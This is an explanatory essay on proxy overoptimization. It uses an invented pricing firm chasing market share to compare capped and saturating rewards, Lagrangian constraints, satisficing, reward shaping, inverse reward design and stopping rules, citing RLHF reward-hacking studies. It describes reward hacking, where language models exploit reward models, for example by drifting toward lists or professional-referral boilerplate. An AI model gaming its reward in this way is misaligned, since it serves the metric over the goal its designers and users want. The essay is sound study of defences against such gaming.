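If many choices earn the full reward, the choice between them has to depend on something else. In the earlier invented example, the firm chose among plans leading to a market share of 50, 70 or 90%, and each plan's score was its share. With a penalty weight of 5, the firm earned less on average ($71.0m) than under its base policy.

If the designer caps the score at 70, the same penalty gives the three plans probabilities of 7%, 84% and 9%, and the average profit rises to $83.9m. Weakening the penalty almost to zero now raises profit further, to $85.0m. The two larger plans have the same score, so training keeps their probabilities in the base policy's ratio of nine to one. The result would be much worse if the base policy had preferred the 90% plan.

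An upper limit on the reward also makes the KL penalty more reliable. If every reward lies between 0 and B and the penalty has weight w, training can't make any choice more than exp(B/w) times as likely as it was under the base policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that limiting rewards limits the total KL divergence, roughly in proportion to B/w. This bound rules out the policy that exploited rare, enormous values of RMS.

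The shape of the reward below the limit also matters. Suppose a language model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values these answers at 1 and 2. With a penalty weight of 1, training on the user's own values raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. The paper proves that the best reward within the limits always has this form, with nothing for answers valued below a threshold and the maximum for those above it. The threshold equals the average value of the trained model's answers to the user.

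This result assumes that the designer knows the user's values. If the designer has only a proxy, a threshold reward gives full marks to a bad answer that the proxy rates slightly too high.

### Saturating rewards for language models

Reward models often learn from pairs of answers, so the difference between two scores represents the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this scale exaggerates small improvements. Suppose people would prefer answer A to a good reference answer 99% of the time, and answer B 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice a difference between A and B, but training on the raw scores with a penalty weight of 1 multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about ten.

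They replace the score r with

log σ(r − reference score), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This new reward rises almost in a straight line when the answer is well below the reference and levels off above it. In the example, B becomes only 1.01 times as likely relative to A. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the base policy's answers to the same question. For harmlessness, it was variations of a polite refusal.

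In the experiments, training on the transformed reward produced better models than training on the raw score at every distance from the base policy, as judged by two other models. It also made the models less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, both of which the raw score had encouraged. Using the same curve with one fixed reference level for every question gave worse results than the raw score. A reference that is too low makes the reward level off before the answers are good, and one that is too high has no effect.

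*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. The reward is σ(r − reference score) without the logarithm, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The table compares versions of a 2-billion-parameter language model after one pass through the training data with a weak KL penalty. A win means an automated judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, after a correction for length.

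| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation either side of the mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, from Fu and colleagues | 70.8% |

One likely reason clipping failed is that its limits rose with the average score, so the reward never had a fixed ceiling. Fixed ceilings did help in a separate test, and lower ones helped more. The log-sigmoid left the model slightly worse than it was at the start, but far better than the raw score did, so the result is compatible with the earlier finding.

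Some of the sigmoid's benefit probably has nothing to do with turning points. The training algorithm in this comparison used a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards made the critic unstable. The sigmoid helped less with an algorithm that has no critic. Fu and colleagues also report that it did little to improve the best copy saved during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, which gave the designer more time to stop. The sigmoid had little to fix in one of the four base models they tested, which showed no collapse with the raw score.

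Rescaling rewards during training can cancel the benefit of saturation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two answers with rewards of 0.990 and 0.991 then become −1 and +1, just as rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 would, so the system pursues a negligible gain as hard as a large one. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) warns of this problem and uses a fixed scale for each stage of training instead. A hard cap also avoids it, because all answers above the cap have exactly the same reward.

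Even without this problem, a saturating reward never becomes completely flat. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues concludes that reshaping the reward fails under very aggressive optimization, and recommends combining it with limits on how far the policy moves.

### Holding each measure at its turning point

Many rewards combine several proxies, each with its own turning point. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model that wrote the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a real reply, and the other measured whether the model's line had the same intent as the real reply, such as asking a question. The researchers used the average of several other measures of text quality and diversity as the goal.

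They first trained the model on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. Both times, performance on the goal rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the results to estimate the best pair of reward values, which differed from the two separate turning points. The rewards were correlated, so raising one also changed the other. Targets based on the pair worked better than targets based on the separate turning points.

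To hold the rewards at these targets, Moskovitz and colleagues used weights, called Lagrange multipliers, that change during training. Each weight moves in proportion to

target − current value.

If a pricing system had a target RMS of 2.5 and the firm's RMS was 2, the weight on RMS in the system's reward would rise. If the firm's RMS was 3, the weight would fall, eventually below zero, and the system would then earn reward by giving up share. Unlike a cap, this pushes a system that has overshot the target back towards it.

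The best version kept the model as close as possible to its base policy while holding both rewards at their targets. A version that treated the targets as minimums did almost as well, although the intent score drifted past its target. A version trained to maximize both rewards without exceeding the targets did less well, probably because training became unstable. The two best versions also beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used as many preliminary runs to find the best weights as to find the targets, ten in each case.

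A more basic limitation is that sometimes no fixed mix of rewards produces the policy that the designer wants. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. In a similar, invented case, a firm must spend at least a third of its months winning customers and at least a third earning profit. Under almost any fixed weights, one activity gives more reward than the other every month, so the system would do only that one. Weights that keep changing can make it alternate. In the paper's method, the policy observes the current weights, so it can respond to them while in use.

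Some designers remove the quantity to be maximized. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the ordinary reward to zero and trains robots only to satisfy a list of constraints, whose weights adjust automatically. This gives the robots no reason to do more than the constraints require.

### Aiming for enough

A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple case in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success to find one whose average reward exceeds a level S. One way to evaluate such an agent is to count only its shortfall below S. If S were a profit of $80m, a firm with a 60% share would have no shortfall, even though it earns $5.3m less than it could.

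A minimum alone doesn't prevent extreme behavior. A system told to reach an RMS of at least 2 may still drive its rival out, since that satisfies the instruction. Aspiration-based agents can therefore have an upper limit too. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent tasked with keeping the expected totals of several measures within an acceptable range. One of its examples is buying ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each.

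Before each step, the agent calculates which totals it can still reach. It then picks any action, possibly at random. If that action alone would take the expected total out of the range, the agent mixes it with one that has the opposite effect. After acting, it updates the range for the remaining steps. The paper proves that the agent meets its target in expectation whenever the target is achievable.

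The freedom to choose among actions leaves room for safety criteria, such as staying close to a default policy or avoiding situations where a malfunction could cause chaos. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these criteria because that would bring back the original problem.

An agent can meet a target on average and still get a bad result. Suppose the pricing agent's acceptable range is an average share of 60 to 75%. It could choose a 90% share with probability 62.5% and a 50% share otherwise. The average share would be 75%, which satisfies the instruction, but the average profit would be $69.0m, whereas any single share within the range would earn at least $81.6m. The paper suggests preferring actions that keep the total fairly stable. Its algorithm also needs a model of the environment with a finite number of states that never repeat, and there is only preliminary evidence that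 agents could learn without such a model.

### When the turning point moves

All of these methods require the designer to choose a cap, a target or an acceptable range. One objection is that anyone who knew the turning point would hardly need a proxy, and that a correct value becomes wrong when the market changes. Moskovitz and colleagues found that setting targets 10% too low or too high hurt performance. With low targets the model improved faster at first but leveled off at a lower quality, while high targets pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

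Suppose new competitors in the invented market make customers harder to keep, so that the last term of the margin formula grows from 0.4s² to 0.529s². The turning point then falls from 71% to 55%. If the term grows to 0.75s², the turning point falls to 40%. The table compares three rewards that the designer set before the change.

| Reward | Profit, turning point at 71% ($m) | Profit, turning point at 55% ($m) | Profit, turning point at 40% ($m) |
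|---|---|---|---|
| RMS, capped at 2.5 | 86.9 | 39.9 | −40.7 |
| RMS, capped at 1.5 | 81.6 | 53.8 | 6.0 |
| Share and margin, both capped | at least 81.6 | 54.7 | 31.4 |
| Best possible | 86.9 | 55.0 | 32.0 |

The second reward leaves a wide safety margin by stopping the firm at a 60% share. This costs $5.3m a year if the market stays the same and saves $13.9m a year if the turning point falls to 55%. If those were the only two possibilities, the lower cap would be worth having when the market spent more than about 28% of the time in its changed state. A designer has to decide how much to pay for this protection without knowing how likely the change is.

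The third reward is the smallest of three numbers: 1, share divided by 60%, and margin divided by 10%. In the original market, the system gets the full reward anywhere between a 60% and an 82% share. When competition cuts the margin, the system gets more reward by giving up some share, settling at about 57% after the smaller change and 43% after the larger one. The designer doesn't have to notice the change or find the new turning point. But this works only because the change reduces one of the measured quantities. If the system kept its margin up by neglecting customer service, the damage wouldn't show in either measure until customers left.

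Taking the smallest of several measures stops a high score on one from making up for a low score on another. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict version for language models that play characters. An answer earns a reward only if it passes three tests, for format, length and diversity. Adding up log-sigmoid rewards has a similar, milder effect. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The two answers have the same total raw score, but the log-sigmoid reward favors the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

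Adding measures also makes training harder. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that an agent learned to satisfy each of several constraints separately, but had much more trouble pursuing its main objective under all of them at once. When the researchers gave an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, the weight on that constraint kept growing until learning collapsed. They prevented this by normalizing the weights. A company that tightened its share and margin targets after a market had changed could unknowingly make them impossible to meet together.

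Examples can help a designer decide how high a score is enough. Weng and colleagues wanted an image generator to produce particular styles, such as oil painting, and used the scores of real examples to set the level at which the reward flattens. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) examined a harmlessness score that runs from −36 to 0 and found that about 90% of the answers above −12 were harmless, so it treats harmlessness as a threshold to meet while maximizing something else. The other 10% or so are a reason to set the threshold higher, and their share could grow once a system starts selecting answers that just pass.

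The designer can also keep estimating the turning point during training. Moskovitz and colleagues tested a search method that repeatedly proposes new targets, trains the model to reach them and measures the goal. It found good targets within a single training run and used much less computation than their original method. But the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer, and in one run it settled on a pair of targets that was better than similar pairs but not the best overall. Every round also requires a new measurement of the goal. A language model's designer can pause training and ask people to rate some answers, but a firm might have to wait a year or more to learn where its profit settles at a new market share, and the market could change again before the search finished.

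## Teaching the system to recognise when the heuristic fails

A firm whose profit takes a year to settle can't keep recalculating caps and targets by hand. It would help if the pricing system could learn when gaining share no longer raises profit, but it can't learn this from market share alone. Suppose profit peaks at a 71% share in one market and at 55% in another, but the system receives no information about profit and everything it observes is the same in both. It will then behave identically in the two markets, however capable it is.

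Every method of teaching a system when to stop therefore needs some signal of the goal. The signal can be rare or late, as with a firm's yearly accounts, the outcome of a finished sales call or a manager's answer to a question. The methods differ mainly in how much the system relies on the heuristic until that signal arrives.

### The heuristic as advice

Suppose the company rewards the system for profit, but profit arrives so late that learning is slow. The company could add a bonus of $1m for each percentage point of market share gained. That would speed up learning but could change which plan is best. In the following invented case, a firm with a 50% share chooses between two plans for the next two years, after which the exercise ends.

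| Plan | Profit over two years ($m) | Profit plus a bonus for share gained | Profit plus a bonus that the firm repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 70% | 168.4 | 188.4 | 118.4 |
| 70%, then 90% | 155.2 | 195.2 | 105.2 |

The plain bonus makes the worse plan look better. In the last column, the system also earns $1m for each point gained, but loses $1m for each point it holds at the end. The bonus is 10 + 10 − 70 = −50 for the first plan and 20 + 20 − 90 = −50 for the second. Both plans get the same bonus, so the choice depends only on profit.

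This is potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. For moving from s to s′, the system receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

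The intermediate terms cancel over any number of steps. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the total reward of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

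Shaping can still speed up learning because it changes when the reward arrives. A system that gives up profit this year to gain share would otherwise register only the loss at first. Shaping credits it for the new share immediately and deducts that credit later, when the profit comes in. *EvIL* (2024) describes this as shortening the system's effective planning horizon. If the potential assigned to each level of market share equaled the most profit the firm could earn from that point on, the system could choose well by looking only one step ahead.

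*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A company could therefore use market share as the potential without knowing the point at which gaining more share starts to reduce profit. But it must still reward profit itself, because with shaping alone every policy would receive the same total reward and the system would have nothing to learn.

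The guarantee covers only the best policy, so the choice of potential can still affect how an agent learns. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids blocked by a wall or a strip of lava with one gap. The agents could see only nearby squares. A potential based on the shortest open path helped them learn the lava task faster. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and led to more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training.

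The deaths occurred because the potential was negative far from the target and zero wherever an episode ended, including in the lava. Halfway along the path, stepping into the lava brought an immediate extra reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. Reaching the target still earned more reward over the whole episode, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet. A company that defined the potential as share minus 100 would have the same problem, since going bankrupt at a 50% share would bring an immediate bonus of 50 points.

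Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress without penalising retreat. An agent could then get about as much reward from moving back and forth between two squares as from reaching the target, and none of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task. A firm given such a bonus for market share could collect it every other year by losing ten points of share and then winning them back.

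### Relying on the heuristic less over time

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let the heuristic stand in for the distant future at first and then withdraw it. Their heuristic is a function h(s) that guesses how much reward will follow from state s. The system trains on

reward + (1 − λ) × γ × h(next state),

and discounts its own future rewards by λγ instead of γ. When λ is 0, the system considers only the immediate reward and the heuristic's guess. When λ is 1, it faces the original problem without the heuristic. The designer raises λ as the system gains experience.

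Unlike a potential, this heuristic doesn't cancel out, so a bad one can lead the system to choose badly until λ reaches 1. Suppose the firm in the invented market can move to any share at once, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The heuristic h is based on the managers' straight line, which adds $1.58m of yearly profit for every point of share. With this discount factor, a constant yearly profit is worth ten times as much in total, so h is ten times the yearly profit given by the line. The table shows the share that the fully trained system would choose.

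| λ | Share chosen | Profit ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 40.0 |
| 0.90 | 85% | 77.9 |
| 0.95 | 78% | 84.4 |
| 0.98 | 74% | 86.5 |
| 1.00 | 71% | 86.9 |

Halfway through the handover, the system still takes the entire market, because the heuristic covers all future years and even a small weight on it can count for more than one year's profit.

Cheng and colleagues found that their method sped up learning in simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm was rewarded only for reaching its target, not for getting closer to it. Ordinary training and potential-based shaping both did poorly, while the new method reached the best performance much sooner. In their tests, shaping did worse than no shaping. They suggest this was because shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which the training algorithm was sensitive, and did not let the algorithm plan over a shorter horizon.

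A good heuristic doesn't have to predict rewards accurately. In an example with ten states in a row, Cheng and colleagues based a heuristic on the results of moving at random, which were poor but improved in the right direction. A heuristic based on a shortsighted policy kept the system from finding the best policy at λ = 0.5, even though the shortsighted policy earned more from the starting state than moving at random did.

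The best schedule may barely reduce the heuristic's influence. For a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ at about 0.95, and performance dropped when λ went above 0.98. That heuristic came from data on the same task and seems to have been sound. In the invented market, stopping at 0.95 would cost the firm about $2.5m a year, so a schedule chosen for fast learning can give a faulty heuristic too much influence. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm that avoids this by shrinking the extra rewards until the policy guarantee holds at the end of training.

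Because of goal misgeneralization, the system may keep following the heuristic even after λ reaches 1, unless its training includes markets where gaining share loses money.

### Learning where the heuristic helps

Fading treats all situations alike, but "gain share" is good advice at 30% and bad advice at 90%. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, have the system learn a separate weight for each situation. It trains on

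true reward + z(s, a) × shaping reward,

where z is the weight for taking action a in state s. A weight of zero ignores the advice, and a negative weight reverses it.

The algorithm alternates between two levels:

1. With the weights fixed, it improves the policy on the combined reward.
2. It runs the new policy and records only the true reward.
3. It estimates how a small change in each weight would have changed the policy, and through it the true reward.
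4. It adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the true reward, then returns to the first step.

The third step is difficult because a weight affects the true reward only by changing what the policy learns. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives the policy the weights as an input, so that it can react to them directly. The second traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update, and the third also accounts for earlier updates.

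They tested the algorithm on a standard problem in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole from falling. An attempt lasts at most 200 steps, and the true reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. In one test, the shaping reward was deliberately harmful. It subtracted 0.1 whenever the pole's tilt decreased, which penalised the agent for straightening the pole. All weights started at 1, so the shaping reward initially counted in full.

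Adding the harmful reward directly kept the agent's performance low throughout training, as did an older method that converts any reward into a potential. In the version of the task where the agent could push with any strength, the two variants that trace policy updates kept the pole up for about 180 steps, and the variant with weights as an input kept it up for about 130. The learned weights became negative, which turned the punishment for straightening the pole into a bonus.

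The advice here was always wrong, so a single weight for all situations would have been enough. Hu and colleagues found that the system did learn faster and better with a single weight. They then made the advice correct when the pole leaned right and wrong when it leaned left, and separate weights for different situations worked best. This second result matters for market share because a pricing system would need a positive weight on gaining share in some markets and a negative one in others.

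In the cart problem, the algorithm had plenty of information about the goal, because each test ran for 1.2 million steps and the agent received a signal at every step showing whether the pole had fallen. A firm that sees its settled profit once a year could use this method only in a simulation, and the weights would reflect the simulation's errors. The weights would also stay the same if competitors later moved the turning point, unless the system could observe something that changes with it, such as the margin.

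People can also read the weights. If the simulation gives "gain share" a negative weight when market share is above 60%, managers can check whether that makes sense before they use the system.

### How sure to be before abandoning a heuristic

A learned weight doesn't say when the evidence against a heuristic is strong enough to act on. Let p be the probability that it has failed. Carrying on is a mistake if it has failed, and quitting is a mistake if it hasn't. The system should abandon the heuristic when

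p × cost of carrying on > (1 − p) × cost of quitting too early.

The expected costs of following the heuristic and dropping it are equal when p, the probability that it has failed, equals the cost of quitting too early divided by the sum of the costs of quitting too early and too late. Suppose following a failed heuristic would cost the firm $30m and dropping a sound one would cost $10m. The threshold is then 10 / (30 + 10), or 25%. If p is above 25%, the firm should stop trying to gain share, even if the heuristic is probably still sound, because following a failed heuristic would cost three times as much as dropping a sound one.

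The probability must be estimated from evidence about the goal. Suppose managers initially put the chance that "gain share" has failed at 10%. Suppose also that quarterly profit falls 60% of the time if the heuristic has failed and 20% of the time if it hasn't. One fall in profit then triples the odds of failure from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises the probability to the 25% threshold. A second fall raises it to 50% if the quarters are independent.

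The rule assumes the firm has to decide now, but often it can find out more first. Suppose an audit costs $1m and settles the question after a quarter, during which a failed heuristic would lose another $5m. Waiting for the audit costs 1 + 5p on average (in $m), compared with 30p for carrying on and 10(1 − p) for quitting. Carrying on is cheapest when p is below 4%, the audit is cheapest between 4% and 60%, and quitting immediately is cheapest above 60%. After two falls in profit, p is 50%, so the audit costs $3.5m on average and quitting costs $5m.

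### Learning when to quit from past cases

Salespeople have to decide on every call whether to keep going or quit, because time spent on an uninterested customer can't be spent on someone else. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, trained a language model to make this decision. They used 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm tried to sell electricity contracts to its mobile customers. Only 5.5% of the calls led to a sale, and the average failed call lasted almost three minutes.

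Once a call is over, the researchers can calculate what quitting at each earlier moment would have gained or lost. The best choice was to quit at the first opportunity if the call failed, and never to quit if it ended in a sale worth more than the time it took. The researchers labeled the transcript at each decision point "wait" or "quit" accordingly and trained the model GPT-4.1 to predict the label from the conversation so far.

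The training data also included moments after the best time to quit, again labeled "quit". Without these examples, an agent that had missed the right moment might not have learned what to do next. Similarly, a pricing system trained only on firms that stop at the turning point may not learn how to respond at a 90% market share.

The model gives a probability that it should quit, and the researchers had to decide how high that probability must be. They set the threshold for the last decision point first and worked backwards. At each point, the model should quit only if quitting is worth more than waiting one more period and then making the best available decision. Salespeople closed about one sale per hour on the phone, so six minutes of calling produced about a tenth of a sale on average. If there were no later chance to quit, a call that needed six more minutes would be worth finishing only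 if the chance of a sale was above 10%.

The table shows results for calls that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Who decides | Sales kept | Hours spent | Change in expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | 132 | 128 | – |
| Agent, at 60 and 90 seconds | 128 | 82 | +33% |
| Agent, at 30, 60 and 90 seconds | 110 | 59 | +37% |

The agent that could quit after 30 seconds saved the most time but lost a sixth of the sales, even though the paper's abstract says it preserved nearly all of them. The increases in expected sales are projections that assume salespeople would spend the saved time on equally promising new calls, and nobody tested this on live calls.

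A fixed time limit did worse than the salespeople at every length Manzoor and colleagues tried. Successful calls last more than ten minutes on average, so a limit short enough to save much time also cuts off many sales. Versions of the same language model that only predicted whether a call would fail did better than the salespeople but worse than the agent. They could often identify calls that were going badly, but they had not been trained to weigh that against the value of waiting.

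The salespeople seemed to wait for customers to say "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), but the phrase came up in the first minute of only 7.4% of the calls that failed. The agent responded to less obvious signs, such as a customer still asking who was calling. A firm could make the salespeople's mistake with market share if it waited for a yearly loss before questioning its strategy. In the invented market, the firm still makes a $40m profit when it has driven out its only rival, so it would never see a loss.

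Hindsight works well for sales calls because quitting is known to end the call without a sale. Pricing is harder because the result of stopping earlier is unknown. If a firm's share rose from 60 to 80%, its records don't show how much profit it would have made by stopping at 70%, since competitors and customers might have acted differently. The firm would need experiments or a simulation to label the best stopping point. Call records also don't show whether a salesperson who gave up would have made a sale by persisting, so the agent can only learn to quit earlier than people do.

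Quitting one approach usually means starting another, and the alternative may need time to prove itself. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, study a lender that already has a working credit-scoring model and is training a new one on additional data. At each review, the lender can switch to the new model, discard it or keep collecting data. Under their assumptions, the best time to decide grows in proportion to

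T^(1/(1 + α)),

where T is the length of time over which the lender could use the new model, and α measures how fast the model improves with data. If α is 0.5 and the lender's horizon is eight times as long, it should wait four times as long before deciding. The costs mainly determine whether switching pays at all.

Their study used real credit data to compare rules for replacing one predictive model with another. A rule based only on current performance sometimes discarded a promising model because its early results were noisy. A rule that also used the model's rate of improvement was more stable and came close to the best possible result. The study did not cover dropping a heuristic inside a policy, but a firm that stops discounting could make the same mistake if it judged the new strategy by its first bad month.

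### Treating the reward as evidence

A system can also treat its reward function as evidence of the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations and much weaker evidence elsewhere, such as when a robot encounters a new kind of terrain.

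The system considers many possible goals and asks how likely the designer would have been to choose this reward if each were the real one. By Bayes' rule,

probability of a goal, given the reward ∝ probability of the reward, given that goal × prior probability of the goal.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption behind the first term on the right: designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good results in the training environment. A goal for which the reward would have worked badly in training therefore becomes unlikely. Goals for which the reward would have worked equally well keep the same relative plausibility.

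Suppose the company chose market share as the reward after looking only at market shares of up to 50%. Three invented accounts of how profit depends on share agree over that range, so the choice of reward isn't evidence for one over another. The system gives each a probability of one third. The table shows yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| Share | Profit keeps rising | Profit peaks near 70% | Profit peaks near 50% | Average | Worst case |
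|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 70% | 101 | 87 | 50 | 79 | 50 |
| 90% | 133 | 68 | 0 | 67 | 0 |

A system that took the reward literally would go to 90% or beyond. One that maximized average profit would choose 70%, and one that maximized worst-case profit would stay at 50%. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways of being cautious, including maximizing the worst case, as the third system does, and comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar baseline.

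The system could also ask someone who knows which account is right. It would then choose a 90, 70 or 50% share depending on the answer, and earn about $97m on average, compared with $79m without asking. The answer is worth up to about $17m a year. At a 30% share it would be worth nothing, because all three accounts recommend the same action there. The system can therefore save its questions for situations that the designer never checked.

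Uncertainty alone doesn't produce this caution. If the system assigned equal odds to profit beyond 50% being above or below the managers' straight line by the same amount, its expected profit would lie on the line and it would keep gaining share. To stop, it has to be risk-averse or account for the fact that proxies tend to fail in one direction when pushed hard.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach can help reduce the harmful side effects of a badly specified reward. Its weak point for a company is the assumption that the system's designers chose the reward sensibly. In Armstrong and Collopy's experiments, many people gave up profit to beat a rival. If such managers chose relative market share as the reward, the system could correctly infer that they wanted to beat the rival, and would then pursue an aim that the owners don't share.

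### Explaining the purpose in words

A designer can tell a language model the goal behind a metric, why raising the metric should serve that goal, and what would show that it no longer does. For example, a company could write that it wants higher relative market share because it expects larger sales to bring higher profit within three years, and that the model should stop and report if margins fall faster than sales grow. The model still needs up-to-date profit figures to detect a fall in margins.

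In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic gives a similar reason for explaining its instructions. It generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic's reasons don't establish how much an explanation changes a model's behavior under pressure to improve a metric.

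Later training can also weaken the effect of an instruction. Manzoor and colleagues found that the exact wording of their prompt made little difference once they had trained the model on the labels. They were comparing different ways of asking for the same decision, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations. Still, it suggests that if a company explains to a model that share is a means to profit, then trains it with a reward for share alone, the training may well override the explanation.

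### When the system breaks a sound heuristic

A system that is allowed to abandon heuristics will sometimes abandon good ones. A heuristic that has worked for decades may reflect knowledge that nobody has written down, and a few bad quarters can make it look wrong.

Suppose a company's system follows 100 heuristics, of which five have failed. Each failed heuristic costs the company $30m if the system keeps following it, and each sound one costs $10m if the system drops it. If the system never drops any, the company loses $150m. Suppose instead that the system detects 90% of failures but wrongly flags 10% of the sound heuristics, and drops every heuristic it flags. On average, it misses half a failure, which costs $15m, and drops 9.5 sound heuristics, which costs $95m. The total is $110m, so the company is better off letting the system use its judgment, even though about two thirds of the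 heuristics it drops were sound.

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the total would be $205m, and the company would do better to forbid exceptions. The break-even rate is about 14%. Since most heuristics in use are presumably sound, even a modest false-alarm rate can cancel the benefit of catching the failures.

False alarms can also become more common when conditions change. Manzoor and colleagues tried their agent, without retraining it, on a campaign six months later that offered a similar contract to customers of a cheaper brand. The version that could quit after 30 seconds kept 275 of 405 sales, or 68%, compared with 83% in the original campaign. The version that waited at least 60 seconds kept 81%, compared with 97%. Expected sales still rose by 16% and 10% respectively, but only because the researchers again assumed a ready supply of new customers. With nobody else to call, the 30-second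 version would have lost the firm 130 sales.

The company can reduce the damage from a false alarm by making the first response easy to reverse. The pricing system might hold its share steady for a quarter and notify a manager instead of giving up customers immediately. If a needless pause costs $2m instead of $10m, and a timely pause still prevents the $30m loss, the threshold for acting falls from 25% to about 6%, so the system can respond to weaker evidence.

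Other rules need a much higher threshold. If wrongly breaking a rule would cost $990m and wrongly keeping it would cost $10m, the system should break it only when it is more than 99% sure that the rule has failed. Few systems can estimate probabilities that reliably in new situations. A company would be wise to treat a ban on price-fixing as a fixed limit and leave any exception to people, but let the system decide whether to chase another point of market share.

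## Testing whether the system drops the heuristic

A company that lets its pricing system decide whether to pursue more market share needs to know how often the system decides well. It can't learn this from the reward earned in training, because below the turning point a system that has learned only to gain share can earn as much as one that has learned when to stop. The company needs a test in which those two systems would behave differently.

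### Measuring the goal separately

The test needs a measure of the goal that wasn't used in training and that the system can't influence. For the invented firm, this could be yearly profit after discounts and advertising, calculated by accountants whose pay doesn't depend on market share. Such measures also have faults, so Wahi asks researchers to state exactly what theirs covers.

The company should record the proxy and the goal as two numbers, because the size of any single "gap" between them depends on the units. Wahi points out that a system can exploit a proxy from the beginning, or raise it without affecting the goal, so a falling goal isn't the only warning sign. The company should also compare the trained system with its base policy and with a simple rule, such as holding share at 50%.

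### Moving the turning point

With a simulator, the company can train the system in markets where the firm is below the turning point, then test it in markets where the firm starts above that point. The test is fair only if the system can observe something that differs between those markets, such as the firm's margin. If the system keeps gaining share, it has learned the heuristic but not its purpose. The company can then train the system on some of the markets where it failed and keep others for the next test.

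A single test market isn't enough, because a system can pass by memorizing "stop at 71%". The tester should change the turning point from trial to trial without telling the system. In the invented market, the tester can do this by changing the last term of the margin formula. The table shows how far four invented systems would fall short of the best possible yearly profit (in $m) in markets with different turning points.

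| System | 40% | 55% | 71% | 85% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to 100% | 342.0 | 143.9 | 46.9 | 11.2 | 136.0 |
| Always stops at an RMS of 2.5 | 72.7 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 23.8 |
| Always stops at a 40% share | 0.0 | 8.9 | 32.5 | 60.3 | 25.4 |
| Gains ten points at a time and goes back one step when profit falls | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The system that stops at a relative market share (RMS) of 2.5 would look perfect if the company tested it only in the original market. Its average loss is close to that of the system that always stops at 40%, but most of its loss comes from stopping late, while all of the 40% system's loss comes from stopping early. A company that recorded only the average wouldn't know which error to correct, so it should record how often each system stops early or late and how much money each error costs.

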